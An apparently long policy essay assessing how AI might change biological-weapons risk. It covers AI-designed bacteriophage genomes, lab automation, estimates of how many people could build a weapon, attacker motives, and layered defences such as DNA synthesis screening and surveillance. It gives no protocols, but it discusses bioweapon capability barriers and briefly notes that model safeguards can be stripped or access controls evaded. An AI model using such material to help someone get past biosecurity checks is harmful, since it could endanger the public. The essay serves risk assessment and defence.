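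Scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, have risen quickly. Chan and colleagues tried AI agents on a newer test, ABC-Bench, and every agent beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at programming laboratory robots. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that its model Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on "some highly complex biological tasks", though this is the company's own assessment. Almost as many specialised tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

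The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. They expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the institute published their answers, so the forecast was off by at least five years.

Those experts expected models to reach this level later than they did, so anyone who relies on models staying below some level for several years should allow for a similar mistake. But the experts misjudged performance on a written test, and answering written questions is the part of biology that most resembles software. Even a five-year error about o3 would not show that a virologist misjudges how long experiments take.

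Even in software, AI's practical benefits lag behind its benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers, working on large projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI tools than without. Models have improved a great deal since then, but writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and designing sequences is a smaller part of a biologist's.

### Genomes that a model wrote

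Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have produced the best evidence that progress in AI can carry over to living things. They built Evo, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as an LLM learns patterns in text, and its successor, Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. The team used the two models to write the 16 genomes that produced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The results became public in 2025, and a fuller announcement followed in August 2026.

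About 5% of the designs worked, according to War on the Rocks, so the team must have tried roughly 300 to get its 16. The models also started from a small, very well-studied natural virus, and every working design was at least 92% identical to some existing virus.

Scientists disagree about how new the 16 genomes are. Chan and colleagues call their novelty substantial, but also cite a later analysis which concluded that Evo 2 produces working viruses only within a narrow range around known ones. Both descriptions can be fair, because a genome that differs from its nearest relative in 8% of its letters is unusual by a virologist's standards but far from a virus invented from nothing. A small difference doesn't guarantee safety, since a few changes can sometimes alter what a virus does.

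The team deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2026) that they "just wanted to be extra careful". Nobody has published an AI-designed human virus, but that is partly by choice, so it is weaker evidence of technical difficulty than failed attempts by well-equipped teams would be.

### What the National Academies said, and what changed

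In a March 2025 assessment, the National Academies considered three tasks of increasing difficulty. Design tools could already produce simple molecules such as toxins, but the harm from these would probably stay local. To help make an existing pathogen more dangerous, the tools could perhaps predict a few specific features. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

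The committee's main reason was a shortage of data. AlphaFold, the model that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. It had the advantage that scientists can measure what it predicts. A virus's behaviour is harder to measure than its sequence. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. Traits such as the ability to spread also depend on many genes and on the host.

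The National Academies use gene therapy as a peaceful example of what more data would achieve. Gene therapy researchers use harmless viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and they have unusually good data on which viral sequences reach which cells. To find a virus that reaches a new target, they still needed several rounds of building and testing to narrow down a large variety of candidates proposed by AI. Vaccine designers likewise told the Academies' committee that AI had sped up their designs but that they still had to test large numbers of them.

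The committee also suggests that viral evolution may be chaotic, with tiny early differences leading to large, unpredictable ones later. This argument seems weaker than the one about data, since weather is also chaotic and forecasters still predict tomorrow's fairly well. Chaos might stop a designer from predicting what a virus will become after a year of spreading, but not what it will do in its first hosts.

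The committee had described AI design of a virus that can copy itself as beyond current tools, but the bacteriophage genomes contradicted this within months of the assessment. A reader in March 2025 would hardly have expected 16 working genomes that year, though one could defend the committee's wording because Evo started from an existing virus and the committee was discussing design from scratch. The committee's conclusion about agents that could cause an epidemic has held up better, since no one has yet published a case of AI designing a working human pathogen.

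The National Academies named four developments that would be worrying, which makes it possible to compare the assessment with later results:

| Development to watch | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models that accurately predict how well a pathogen spreads and how it causes disease | Models predict some single traits of known viruses, as they already did in 2025. |
| AI design of infectious agents that fully replicate | Achieved for viruses of bacteria that closely resemble known ones. |
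| Designs that need little or no laboratory testing | Close for some proteins. For whole bacteriophages, about 95% of designs failed. |
| Better automated laboratories run by AI | Robots have done some routine cell work and DNA assembly. |

The committee treated its findings as provisional and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for new datasets and checks what models can do once the data exist. For example, if somebody published good data linking viral sequences to disease severity, evaluators would test whether models could predict severity. Large biological datasets take years to collect, so watching for them may give earlier warning than a model's test scores. The bacteriophage result suggests a limit to this approach, because Evo learned from DNA sequences that were already available.

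### What happens when only design gets faster

Suppose one cycle of a project takes 50 days: 10 to design a sequence, 15 to build it, 20 to test it and 5 to learn from the results. These numbers are invented. If AI made design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, design would take one day and the whole cycle would take 41, a reduction of 18%.

Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law:

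S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

S is how many times faster the whole cycle becomes, p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Here p is 0.2 and s is 10, so S is 1.22. If design took no time, S would be only 1.25, because the other 40 days would remain.

AI can also speed up learning from results. Hindustan Times describes a project in which about 2,000 OpenAI agents analysed data on roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If the learning stage also became ten times as fast, the cycle would take 36.5 days, making it 1.37 times as fast as before. The mouse project fits the pattern because the agents analysed measurements that other people had already made.

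The time saved by speeding up design depends on how much of the 50-day cycle design takes. If it took 40 days, making it ten times as fast would cut the cycle to 14 days. Design used to take most of the time for some problems, and AI has changed work on those a great deal. But sceptics such as Sundaram, who calls the move into the physical world a "significant pinch point", are talking about work in which testing takes most of the time.

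### Faster laboratories

Automated laboratories could shorten the stages that AI design does not. Bengio and colleagues report that cloud laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet, can cut some research from months to hours. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, with AI agents writing its instructions and watching for errors. In three other experiments, a simpler robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions written by an OpenAI model. Some laboratories have joined the stages of protein engineering into a cycle that runs with little human help.

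Demonstrations like these do not show that ordinary laboratories work this way. The War on the Rocks commentator, who engineers biological molecules with AI, calls the level of automation in cell culture "pitiful" and expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s. Even the bacteriophage project needed a lot of manual work to turn its designs into viruses.

Robots also cannot make cells grow much faster. Suppose 14 of the 20 testing days in the imaginary project are spent waiting for cells to grow, and robots do all the other building and testing work four times as fast. Building falls from 15 days to 3.75, and testing from 20 to 15.5. If AI also speeds up design and learning, the cycle takes about 21 days, and three quarters of that is testing. Automation can cut months to hours only where handling, queues and staff time caused most of the original delay.

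### Fewer tests

A project's length also depends on how many cycles it needs, and better designs can reduce that number. The National Academies acknowledge this when they say that AI tools help researchers select designs and so cut the amount of testing to something potentially manageable. In the table, the imaginary project needs ten cycles without AI and three if the designs are much better:

| Assumption | Days per cycle | Cycles | Total days | Times faster |
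|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 10 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Design ten times as fast | 41 | 10 | 410 | 1.2 |
| Design and learning ten times as fast | 36.5 | 10 | 365 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus robots | 20.75 | 10 | 208 | 2.4 |
| Design ten times as fast, and better designs | 41 | 3 | 123 | 4.1 |
| All of these | 20.75 | 3 | 62 | 8.0 |

In this example, better designs help more than robots do, and far more than designs that are merely produced faster. People who argue about pace should therefore pay most attention to the hit rate, which is the share of designs that work when tested.

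The success rate has risen sharply for one kind of problem, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have needed to test about 3,000 designs at the earlier rate and only five at the later one. At the bacteriophage team's rate of 5%, it would need 59. The commentary concludes that a small team can now do, at low cost, what one person could not usefully attempt in a year.

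The commentary extrapolates from other fields to predict that the hit rate for whole viruses will soon rise too. The National Academies' argument about data is a reason for caution. A laboratory can cheaply run thousands of tests of whether proteins attach to their targets, and use each result to help train the next model. There is no comparable way to measure how well a new virus spreads between people. The hit rate may therefore rise quickly for viruses that only have to grow in a dish, but much more slowly for viruses with the properties needed to cause an epidemic.

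The design cycle matters most to a skilled team or a state that wants something new. Someone who only wants to copy a known virus doesn't need to design one, so the relevant speed for him is how fast AI models get better at guiding people through laboratory work. That progress depends mainly on software, although he would still have to wait for his cells to grow.

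## Who would want to use a biological weapon?

Faster laboratory work and better AI models lead to an attack only if somebody wants to carry one out. Righetti rated as poor the evidence on how many capable people would try. Laboratory trials and model tests cannot improve that evidence because they do not measure human motives.

### Why most attackers would choose something else

The practitioners Olvera interviewed think biological attacks are rare partly because the weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. She argues that people who want to do harm still weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. An attacker cannot decide when a virus will strike or keep it away from his own side. A government could vaccinate its population first, but could hardly hide that from its enemies. Olvera concludes that for almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a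 cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, similarly says that nobody could predict how a released pathogen would behave in a human population.

Terrorists' known uses of AI so far fit this argument. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in a speech on 13 October 2026 that the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him citing drones as one example and mentioning biological weapons only as a danger "not yet realised". The former Boko Haram members Antonia Juelich interviewed had also used AI for explosives but not for biological weapons.

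But much of Olvera's argument depends on contagion. A person who uses a toxin, or a disease that does not pass between people, can choose the time and target much as he could with a chemical weapon. In 2025, police in India investigated a doctor and several others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making ricin, a poison. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, it is unclear whether the answers helped them. If the allegations are true, these people wanted a biological weapon, though not one that could start an epidemic. Olvera's argument is therefore strongest against the pandemic scenarios that most worry AI-safety researchers, and weaker against small attacks.

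The risk of contagion is a better explanation for why people don't use contagious weapons than for why they don't build them. The Soviet Union put a smallpox weapon into production despite that risk.

Olvera accepts that motives could change. A pathogen that harmed only people of a particular ancestry or sex, if anyone could make one, would be much easier to direct at chosen victims. Large economic shifts might leave more people angry enough to consider mass killing. AI might also suggest ideas to an attacker. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, told The New York Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". He was playing an attacker, so this shows that a model can develop a plan further than its user intended, but not that it can make someone want to kill.

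### People who want mass death

A few people want mass death itself, as R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo did, so they have no practical aim in Olvera's sense. They may see uncontrolled spread as an advantage, and some are willing to die themselves. They would still care about reliability, since an outbreak that dies out is a failure for them too. But two of the main objections to biological weapons, that nobody can aim them and that they endanger the user, would hardly deter such people.

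McCallum suggested that this interest is more widespread. Answering questions after his speech, he said that many terrorists "would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons and had found them hard to get. If so, difficulty has held back at least some people who, by Olvera's argument, would lose interest anyway. But he was speaking of all three kinds of weapon together, and a terrorist who wants one may still not spend years making it when he could use explosives next month.

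AI-safety researchers' concern holds even if few people want to use a biological weapon. AI Frontiers, quoted in Armageddon Prose's *AI DIY Bioweapons, International Law, and the Problem of Attribution*, argues that the risk has been low because only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had the skills to start a pandemic, and none was inclined to. It says the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if LLMs gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people.

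Going from 300 people to 300 million would be a millionfold increase, but Active Site's trial showed that having access to a chatbot is not the same as having a virologist's skills. The argument still holds with a smaller increase. If one capable person in a million were willing, a thousand capable people would probably include no one willing, while ten million would include about ten.

### How many people could do it now?

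The two experts whom Olvera asked about the misuse of viral genomes were Matt Sharkey of RAND and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute. Each started with a number of Americans who work in biology and removed those who lacked something an attacker would need:

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | About 100,000, all in universities | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry |
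| Share with the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Share with the specialist knowledge, or able to work it out | About a third | 10% |
| Share who could work unsupervised for long enough | No reduction | 1% |
| People left | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey also estimated that about 75% of his starting group had the basic laboratory skills. His total follows only if the 20–30% is a share of the whole starting group. If he meant a share of that 75%, the total should be 5,000 to 7,500, which makes little difference here.

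The totals differ partly because Montague included private companies from the start, while Sharkey thought that adding them could multiply his figure by 1.5 to 3, to between 9,000 and 30,000. If Montague had started with Sharkey's 100,000 academics, his conditions would have left ten people, about one eight-hundredth of Sharkey's total. Equipment and knowledge account for a factor of about eight in that 800-fold difference, and supervision accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

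Montague's and Sharkey's estimates differ mostly because they disagree about whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. Their disagreement about how hard the specialist stage is matters far less. Without the condition on supervision, Montague would have counted 4,000 to 7,000 people, which is close to Sharkey's estimate. That condition rests on a rough guess about how closely colleagues watch each other. Researchers could improve the guess without any dangerous experiment by studying how laboratories supervise their staff and keep track of equipment.

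AI could change some of these conditions more than others. If a model gave everyone with the right equipment the knowledge they lacked, Sharkey's total would triple to between 20,000 and 30,000. Montague's would rise tenfold, but only to between 400 and 700, because a chatbot cannot give anyone a private laboratory. It might shorten the project, though, which would leave less to hide. Neither estimate includes novices, who have no laboratory.

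### From capable people to expected attacks

We estimate how often such people would attempt an attack by multiplying their number by the share who would try in a given year. The table uses 55 people for Montague, 8,000 for Sharkey, and 25,000 for Sharkey if AI supplied all the missing knowledge. The yearly share is either one in 20 million, as the more worried of the two imaginary analysts assumed, or one in 100,000, a much higher figure included for comparison.

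| Share who would try each year | 55 capable people | 8,000 capable people | 25,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 million | One attempt in 360,000 years | One in 2,500 years | One in 800 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 1,800 years | One in 12.5 years | One in 4 years |

These figures cover only laboratory workers in the United States and one kind of attack. With the lower share, neither expert's estimate gives much cause for concern, but with the higher share, Sharkey's estimate would be alarming even without AI.

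The lack of attacks gives limited help in choosing between the two shares. Suppose 8,000 people were capable throughout the past ten years and none of them tried. That is 80,000 person-years without an attempt, so by the rule of three, one could be 95% confident that the yearly share who tried was below about one in 27,000. With only 55 capable people, the limit would be about one in 180.

The two reassuring claims therefore weaken each other. If almost nobody can make such a weapon, as Montague thinks, the lack of attacks is weak evidence of how many people would use one. Someone who relies on his estimate needs separate evidence that few people want to use one, such as Olvera's argument about what an attacker would gain and lose, before concluding that wider access would be safe.

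### Are the capable and the willing the same people?

Multiplying capability by intent also requires care about whose intent it is. The expected number of dangerous people is

E = N × P(C) × P(W | C)

N is the population, P(C) is the share who are capable, and P(W | C) is the share of capable people who are willing. P(W | C) equals the share of willing people in the whole population only if ability and willingness are independent.

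In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, 8,000 are capable of making a biological weapon and 300 are willing to use one. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.008, which means the chance that such a person exists is less than one in a hundred. But the traits may well be related. Years of training demand patience and cooperation, and give people a career to lose, so capable people may be less willing than average. If they were a tenth as willing, the expected number would fall to 0.0008. On the other hand, people who want such a weapon can seek out training or recruit someone already trained, as al-Qaeda did when it paid a microbiologist. If capable people were ten times as willing as average, the expected number would be 0.08.

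AI matters more if long training is the reason few people have both the skill and the desire to build a biological weapon. A novice who learns from a chatbot does not have to finish a doctorate or work for years beside colleagues who might notice something wrong. And most people who make a serious effort to learn how to build a weapon would want one. If AI let one in a hundred of the 300 willing people succeed, the country would have three people both willing and able to build a weapon instead of a small fraction of one, while the total number of capable people would hardly change. The number of chatbot users is therefore a misleading measure of the risk, and so is the small amount the average user learns.

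Sceptics have a good answer to this example, which is that willing people already have the internet. In Active Site's trial, novices who had only the internet did about as well on the core tasks as those with LLMs. If one willing novice in a hundred could succeed with a 2025 model, a few should probably have succeeded without one. Nobody is known to have done so, which suggests that far fewer than 300 people are willing to put in the work, or that the parts of the job that the trial didn't test stop almost everyone. A much better model could change the result only in the second case.

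### Which attackers does each side fear most?

AI-safety researchers tend to worry most about lone novices and very small groups, because there are so many potential novices and nobody is watching most of them. Developers' safety thresholds reflect this worry when they are based on whether a model could help someone with only a basic technical background. McCallum shares the worry to some extent. He said that, of all the ways people might misuse AI, he would give the greatest weight to its potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons". He worried that relatively unsophisticated people could become more capable if a model's safeguards failed. He also worried that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before, which would probably require skilled teams.

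His warning deserves some weight because MI5 has secret information about what terrorists want. But he did not cite any plot in which AI had advanced a biological weapon, and he spoke only about what could happen with such weapons. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", so the service evidently thinks some of the claims need checking.

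Many biosecurity specialists worry more about people who already have training and equipment than about novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London calls such people the most serious concern at present, according to enikos.gr's summary of a Guardian article about McCallum's warning. She thinks AI strengthens existing expertise, for example by helping researchers find changes that would make a pathogen more dangerous, but does not remove the need for it. A novice with the right information, she argues, would still lack practical experience, materials and a way to test the result. She had already doubted the popular picture two years earlier, when Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

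Trained insiders fit her description best. They have the skills and often the access, as Bruce Ivins did, but they usually hold back because they do not want to hurt anyone or would get caught. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved scientists, but EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes that the company did not claim they intended harm.

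McCallum and Lentzos could both be right about what AI does. If AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by four, a novice's chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, a partly trained person's from 50% to 80%, and a leading expert's from 99% to 99.7%. The novice gains most in proportion, but the partly trained person gains 100 times as much in percentage points. With these invented numbers, novices would add more to the danger only if willing novices outnumbered willing people with partial training by more than 100 to one. Nobody knows that ratio, which again depends on whether training and malice are correlated.

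In an organised group, every member has to accept the plan, and any of them might talk to the police. AI could help such a group most by letting it work with fewer members. The group's ability to use AI's advice would also depend on what its members already knew. An analysis from the University of Cambridge calls this ability to take in and apply new knowledge "absorptive capacity".

States have the most resources but also the strongest reasons for restraint, because they have populations to protect and enemies who can retaliate. They may still want a weapon as a deterrent, or for secret use on a small scale. Richard Moulange thinks AI has lowered the barriers for novices, but in his 80,000 Hours interview he also worries about AI helping state programmes. Which precautions are worthwhile depends on the attacker, because filters on public chatbots may stop a novice, but a government can run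 its own model without them.

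## How well would defences work?

Filters on public chatbots are one of several layers of defence. Other model safeguards, checks on DNA orders and police work also aim to prevent the release of a biological agent. Disease surveillance, vaccines, drugs and physical protection such as cleaner indoor air limit the harm after a release. Biosecurity specialists and AI-safety researchers mostly agree that no single layer is enough. They disagree, often within each group, about how much protection the layers provide together and whether they will be ready in time.

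### Before a release

Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and they also filter conversations and reserve some abilities for vetted users. They can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This seems to have worked for Evo 2, which performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*.

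A developer loses control of its safeguards once it publishes a model for anyone to download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team found that capable actors could remove these safeguards at little cost. Vetting users can also fail. Anthropic said of the five cases it disclosed in September that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that it needs evidence about users' accounts and institutions to tell who is legitimate.

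Safeguards also hinder people working on defences. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, a useful step in making drugs. Axios notes that the company does not offer this ability for general use in its most capable model.

The next layer is synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In his War on the Rocks commentary, Jason Kaelber considers this the clearest place to intervene. Of the materials someone would have to buy to make a virus, only the DNA points to a particular type of virus, while the cells and enzymes have routine medical and industrial uses.

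Screening of DNA orders is voluntary in most places. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. His own company would gain if the law made its competitors pay for screening too, but the incentive he describes is real. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a bill introduced in January 2026 would require American suppliers to screen orders and customers.

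Screening also works less well when a dangerous sequence does not resemble a known one. A US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require suppliers to catch dangerous sequences by what they do. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government had not issued its promised guidance. The new standard is hard to meet because biologists often cannot tell what an unfamiliar sequence will do. This weakness may matter more in future than it does now. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the easy design of novel organisms as considerably beyond today's most advanced AI.

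Police and intelligence agencies could catch attackers whom the other checks miss, especially if companies share their suspicions. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that an attacker who deals with several AI companies and suppliers may look harmless to each of them but suspicious to someone who sees all the records.

Suppose one attacker is hiding among a million customers, and each of three companies wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. A single company would give the police 10,000 false leads. If the police investigated only people flagged by all three, they would have about one false lead, provided the companies' mistakes were unrelated. But all three might easily flag the same innocent person, such as a vaccine researcher who studies a dangerous virus. Requiring all three flags would also let more attackers through.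 If each company independently spots an attacker 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time.

### After a release

Surveillance means noticing an outbreak through sources such as doctors' reports, laboratory tests or sewage monitoring. It can fail even when officials know what to look for. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article recounts how H5N1 bird flu spread from American poultry farms to cattle in 2024 and infected more than 70 people. The data were incomplete and preventive measures came slowly. Mass-producing a vaccine would have required extra federal money and changes to production lines.

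The Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, has endorsed the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Jeff Coller, who organised a symposium on mRNA technology and national security in January 2026, objects in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that the target assumes a natural disease that emerges from animals in one place. After a deliberate release, the first sign might be sick patients, which leaves less time to study the virus.

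Suppose the number of cases doubles every week, officials discover the outbreak at 100 cases, and a vaccine is ready 100 days later. By then there would be about 2 million cases. If officials discovered the outbreak two weeks earlier, at 25 cases, there would be about 500,000 when the vaccine was ready. If they discovered it at 100 cases but cleaner air and masks slowed the doubling to every two weeks, there would be about 14,000.

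These numbers are invented, and halving an epidemic's growth rate would take a lot of clean air, but the example shows why some specialists want physical protection in place before an epidemic starts. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of live virus in a room even if nobody has identified it yet. They would do little against a disease that spreads mainly by touch or in food, and they have to be paid for and installed before they can protect anyone.

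### Are known viruses most of the problem?

Kaelber argues that near-term AI risk is similar to the risk from natural pandemics, synthetic biology and older weapons programmes. He says current models can modify and recombine viruses but cannot invent one from scratch, so any attack would probably involve a relative of a virus that virologists already study. He concludes that the "cornerstone of defense" is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. Much of that preparation would also help in natural outbreaks.

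He does not expect much from slowing the leading AI companies or strengthening their safeguards. The tools that matter most for designing a virus are specialised ones, which other teams built with a fraction of those companies' resources.

But Kaelber also says that AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses, including in ways that make them resistant to current drugs. Stockpiled drugs could therefore fail against a virus from a familiar family. Knowledge of the virus's relatives would help researchers design a new drug, but someone would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

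People on the other side give that delay more weight. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) calls the view that AI will favour defence too optimistic, because finding one serious weakness in human biology is easier than making and distributing a countermeasure for everyone. Kevin Esvelt's two worries, foreign supplies of raw materials and falling public trust, also concern delivery. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people who had lost that trust might refuse to take it.

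Another common argument is that the attacker has to succeed only once. Coller says this of the screening bill, which "would have to fail only once". For a single attempt, however, the advantage is the other way round, since the attacker has to get past every layer and the defenders have to stop him at only one. The argument becomes stronger as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

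1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

With one attempt in a century, the chance would be 1%. How worrying the argument is therefore depends on how many people try, which is also the question in the dispute about motive.

### What happened with COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 came from a known family, and earlier research on related coronaviruses helped scientists design a candidate vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence. This supports Kaelber's view that knowledge of existing viruses helps against a new one.

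The first Americans outside trials received doses about eleven months later, and a year after that, most people in low-income countries had still not received one. If the design work took five of the 330 days before those first doses, an AI that did it instantly would have shortened the wait by 1.5%. AI might also shorten the trials by choosing candidates that are more likely to work, but it cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner.

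Through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, the US government saved more time by buying manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which vaccine would work. Coller wants a permanent version, set up by law so that it outlasts changes of president. It would be hard to keep funding because it might sit unused for decades.

COVID-19 also showed how hard it is to judge preparedness in advance. The Global Health Security Index rates countries on their plans, laboratories and health systems, and its 2019 edition ranked the United States first. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* cites the ranking as a failed prediction, because the index had rated countries such as Vietnam and Samoa as poorly prepared. The paper argues that the index gave too little weight to leadership, culture and universal healthcare.

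A few striking cases don't prove that the index is useless. Samoa is a remote island state that could close its borders, and death tolls depend on a population's age and on how carefully a government counts. Still, these cases are a reason for caution about judging a country's defences from a list of its laboratories and plans. Participants in the workshop at Lawrence Livermore may be right that most of the technology exists, but the United States had a great deal of technology in 2020 and still fared badly against COVID-19.

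### RAND's plan for different attackers

A RAND plan published in August 2026, with Guerra as lead author, combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands the screening of products and customers. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and attribution (working out who was responsible).

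RAND's plan covers only disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, or about 70 million deaths based on the confirmed toll of 7 million. In RAND's podcast on the plan, Guerra points out that a natural pandemic has already reached a comparable scale: the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Righetti's model also counts far smaller epidemics, so someone could think RAND's scenario very unlikely and still worry about the ones he models.

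The RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with AI and biology capabilities close to America's. Lone attackers often depend on a public chatbot and a commercial supplier, so refusing them information or materials may stop them. A state can get round such restrictions, but it may hold back if it thinks others would identify it and retaliate, or that the attack would achieve little.

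RAND counts public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence as well as treatment. The Belfer Center calls a similar idea "deterrence by resilience", meaning that a country makes biological attacks less attractive by showing that it can contain them.

Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, and the FBI took years to reach its conclusion about the anthrax letters. A report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* finds that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack. RAND's plan may work least well against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had enough money to get round some restrictions and too little fear of punishment to be deterred. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) confirms that the RAND team found ideologically driven groups hard to deter, though fairly vulnerable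 to disruption.

ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several lose much of their value if the United States acts alone. Guerra's team therefore argues for starting before the danger is undeniable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to early regulation applies more to new restrictions on biological data, which could slow research for no benefit if the threat were small, than to disease surveillance, which would be useful whatever AI turns out to do.

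### When layers fail together

Several weak layers can make a strong defence if they fail independently. Suppose there are four, and each stops 73% of attempts. The share that gets through all four is

0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.5%

Out of 1,000 attempts, about five would succeed.

Now suppose the 73% is an average over two kinds of attacker. Lone attackers make 900 of the 1,000 attempts, and each layer stops them 80% of the time. Well-resourced teams make the other 100, and each layer stops them only 10% of the time. The layers are no weaker on average, but 67 attempts now succeed instead of five, almost all of them by teams. A team that gets past the first layer will probably get past the others for the same reasons.

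| Defence | Lone attackers who get through | Teams that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 1.4 | 65.6 | 67 |
| A fifth layer of the same kind | 0.3 | 59.0 | 59 |
| Four layers, and deterrence that puts off half the teams | 1.4 | 32.8 | 34 |

In this example, a fifth layer of the same kind prevents about eight successful attacks, while deterrence prevents about 33. The numbers are invented, and real attackers do not fall neatly into two types, but this difference is the reason for designing defences around different attackers.

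Layers of defence can also share a fault. Chatbot filters, DNA screening and diagnostic tests may all rely on knowledge of existing pathogens, so one unfamiliar pathogen could weaken all three. If a shared fault disabled every layer in one attempt out of 20, at least 5% of attempts would get through, however well the layers worked the rest of the time. But if Kaelber is right that attackers will be limited to relatives of known viruses for some years, this fault is a less urgent concern than the difference between lone attackers and teams.

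### Would AI help the defenders too?

Both professions are divided over how well defences would work. Kaelber, who works in both biology and AI, expects biological design tools to produce cures before they cause harm. Coller, who also supports new vaccine technology, fears that a machine can already design a pathogen faster than people can create the countermeasure. Both could be right, because AI might produce many good medicines for existing diseases, when there are years to test each one, but there could still be too little time to develop and test one during an attack.

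OpenAI and Anthropic have offered money for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, and newer companies are building tools specifically for defence. One start-up, Radical Numerics, says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If the model works outside the company's own tests, it could help with unfamiliar sequences, which are a weak point for both screening and diagnosis.

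Much of the disagreement is about data. Vaccine designers want large datasets that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, but a model trained on the same datasets could learn to make a virus more dangerous. Guerra told Axios that she wants ambitious public projects to produce biological data for curing diseases. She wants only legitimate scientists to be able to see the datasets most open to misuse. That would require a more reliable way of identifying legitimate scientists than Anthropic's access controls provided.

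## Should case studies or probability forecasts guide the estimate?

How much to spend on defences depends partly on how likely an attack is, which nobody can observe directly. To judge that likelihood, scholars of weapons programmes study past cases closely, while forecasters ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. People who know the same facts can reach quite different conclusions depending on which method they trust.

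### From a case to a mechanism

In a case study, a scholar reconstructs one programme from documents and interviews and looks for the cause of each delay. She then describes each cause as a general mechanism and asks whether it would also affect a new group with new tools.

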